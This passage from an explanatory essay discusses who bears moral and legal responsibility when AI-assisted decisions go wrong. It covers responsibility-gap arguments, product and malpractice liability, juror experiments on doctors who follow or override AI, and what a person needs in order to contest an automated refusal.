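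*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person of high enough rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This guarantees that someone will answer for the weapon's actions, but agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. If she has no power over when and how others use the weapon, she has only volunteered to be a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system she does not control.

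Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the duty to prevent future harm. Matthias's argument is strongest for culpability. If a hospital tested its cancer detector properly and monitored it, perhaps nobody is to blame for one missed tumour. The hospital may still have to explain itself, compensate the patient and look for similar cases. Montgomery likewise argues that responsibility has to stay with the people who designed, bought and configured the software, because software is not a person.

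Robodebt does not support the idea of a responsibility gap, because its method was arithmetic and lawyers had warned against it. In the Dutch case, the officials who used the model could not see how it worked, but managers had chosen to give them scores without reasons. An institution that claims a fault could not have been known should first have to show that it checked for faults.

### Whom the law makes pay

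Institutions are usually the easiest to hold liable. They are responsible for their employees' negligence at work, and courts have been unreceptive to the argument that software is separately responsible for its errors. Air Canada, for example, lost a case in which it tried to blame its chatbot.

Whether the reviewer is personally liable depends on her profession. Patients can sue a doctor for negligence. A recruiter in the western United States faces much less personal risk, because the federal appeals court there has held that individual supervisors are not liable under the main federal laws on race and age discrimination. It reasoned that employers that must pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly correct the supervisor. Judge Lin declined to extend this protection to Workday, which is not an employee with limited resources and, on the facts alleged, is not tightly controlled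 by its customers.

Vendors also face liability for defective products. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient whose tumour the software missed could therefore claim under it, but not a man who lost his livelihood because software misread his diploma.

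### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

In malpractice cases, American juries often decide whether a physician acted reasonably. Two experiments have tested how AI advice affects that judgement. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a cancer patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice.

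Participants judged physicians more reasonable when they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than when they rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no comparable advantage. Participants thus gave some weight to following the AI as well as to following normal practice.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 50.0% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Agreement with the AI gave the radiologist no clear protection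 compared with using no AI, so the software could hurt her defence much more than it could help.

A radiologist who knows this has a legal reason to defer to the AI even when she disagrees with it and is usually right. Suppose the AI flags spots in 1,000 patients that she considers harmless, and she is right about 980 of them. If she clears them all, she misses 20 cancers and could face 20 lawsuits, each with a record showing that the AI had flagged the spot. If she recalls all 1,000 patients, she avoids those lawsuits, but 980 healthy people have needless tests, for which they will hardly ever sue.

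Doctors ordered needless tests out of fear of lawsuits long before AI, and an AI flag strengthens that incentive. A licensing board could have the same problem. If a reviewer overrides the AI's recommendation to refuse an applicant who later harms a client, her override is evidence against her. But an applicant she wrongly refuses on the AI's advice will rarely be able to prove the mistake.

The experiments measured participants' opinions, not what doctors do. Participants read short descriptions online, without expert witnesses or deliberation, and most real claims never reach a jury. That reviewers change their decisions for this reason is still an inference. Bernstein and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less likely to side with the patient. An institution can similarly help its reviewers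 by recording the AI's error rate alongside each override and promising in advance to defend any override the reviewer gave reasons for.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

The man whose application the licensing board refused because its AI misread his diploma must first be told that software took part in the decision. There has been little litigation over hiring tools, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many applicants do not know employers use them. Even a lawsuit may not reveal that an employer used one. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions as showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI.

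The reasons also have to be specific enough to answer. If the board writes that it could not match his diploma to an accredited college, he can send proof, but he would not know what to send if it wrote only that he "did not meet our standards". A general account of how the software works would not help him either, just as an explanation of averaging would not have told Amato which fortnights the government had got wrong.

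The applicant needs the data behind the board's refusal, including what the software extracted from his diploma and what it recommended, but he does not need the source code. The Dutch parents' blacked-out files and Markey's homemade replica both show what happens when people can't get this material. The board should also have to prove its own claims. Robodebt instead made people disprove the debts it claimed they owed, and those who had thrown away old payslips could not do so.

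The person who hears his objection must be able to change the result and must do more than consult the same misread record. Timing matters as much as authority, since a job may be gone before an employer's review ends, even if the review meets Colorado's deadlines. Where the institution is demanding money, it should stop collecting until the review is over, unlike in Amato's case, where she lost her refund before she could object.

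Finally, a successful challenge should help the other people affected by the same error, so the board's head of quality has to search for matching refusals after a reversal. Suppose the AI has misread 60 diplomas from one country and three of the refused applicants, or one in 20, appeal. If the board corrects only those three decisions, 57 mistakes remain. It should have to reopen the other cases without waiting for a complaint and publish what it finds. Carney's rulings could have prompted such a search in 2017. The Australian government started repaying people who had never complained only in 2020, after Amato's case and the filing of a class action.
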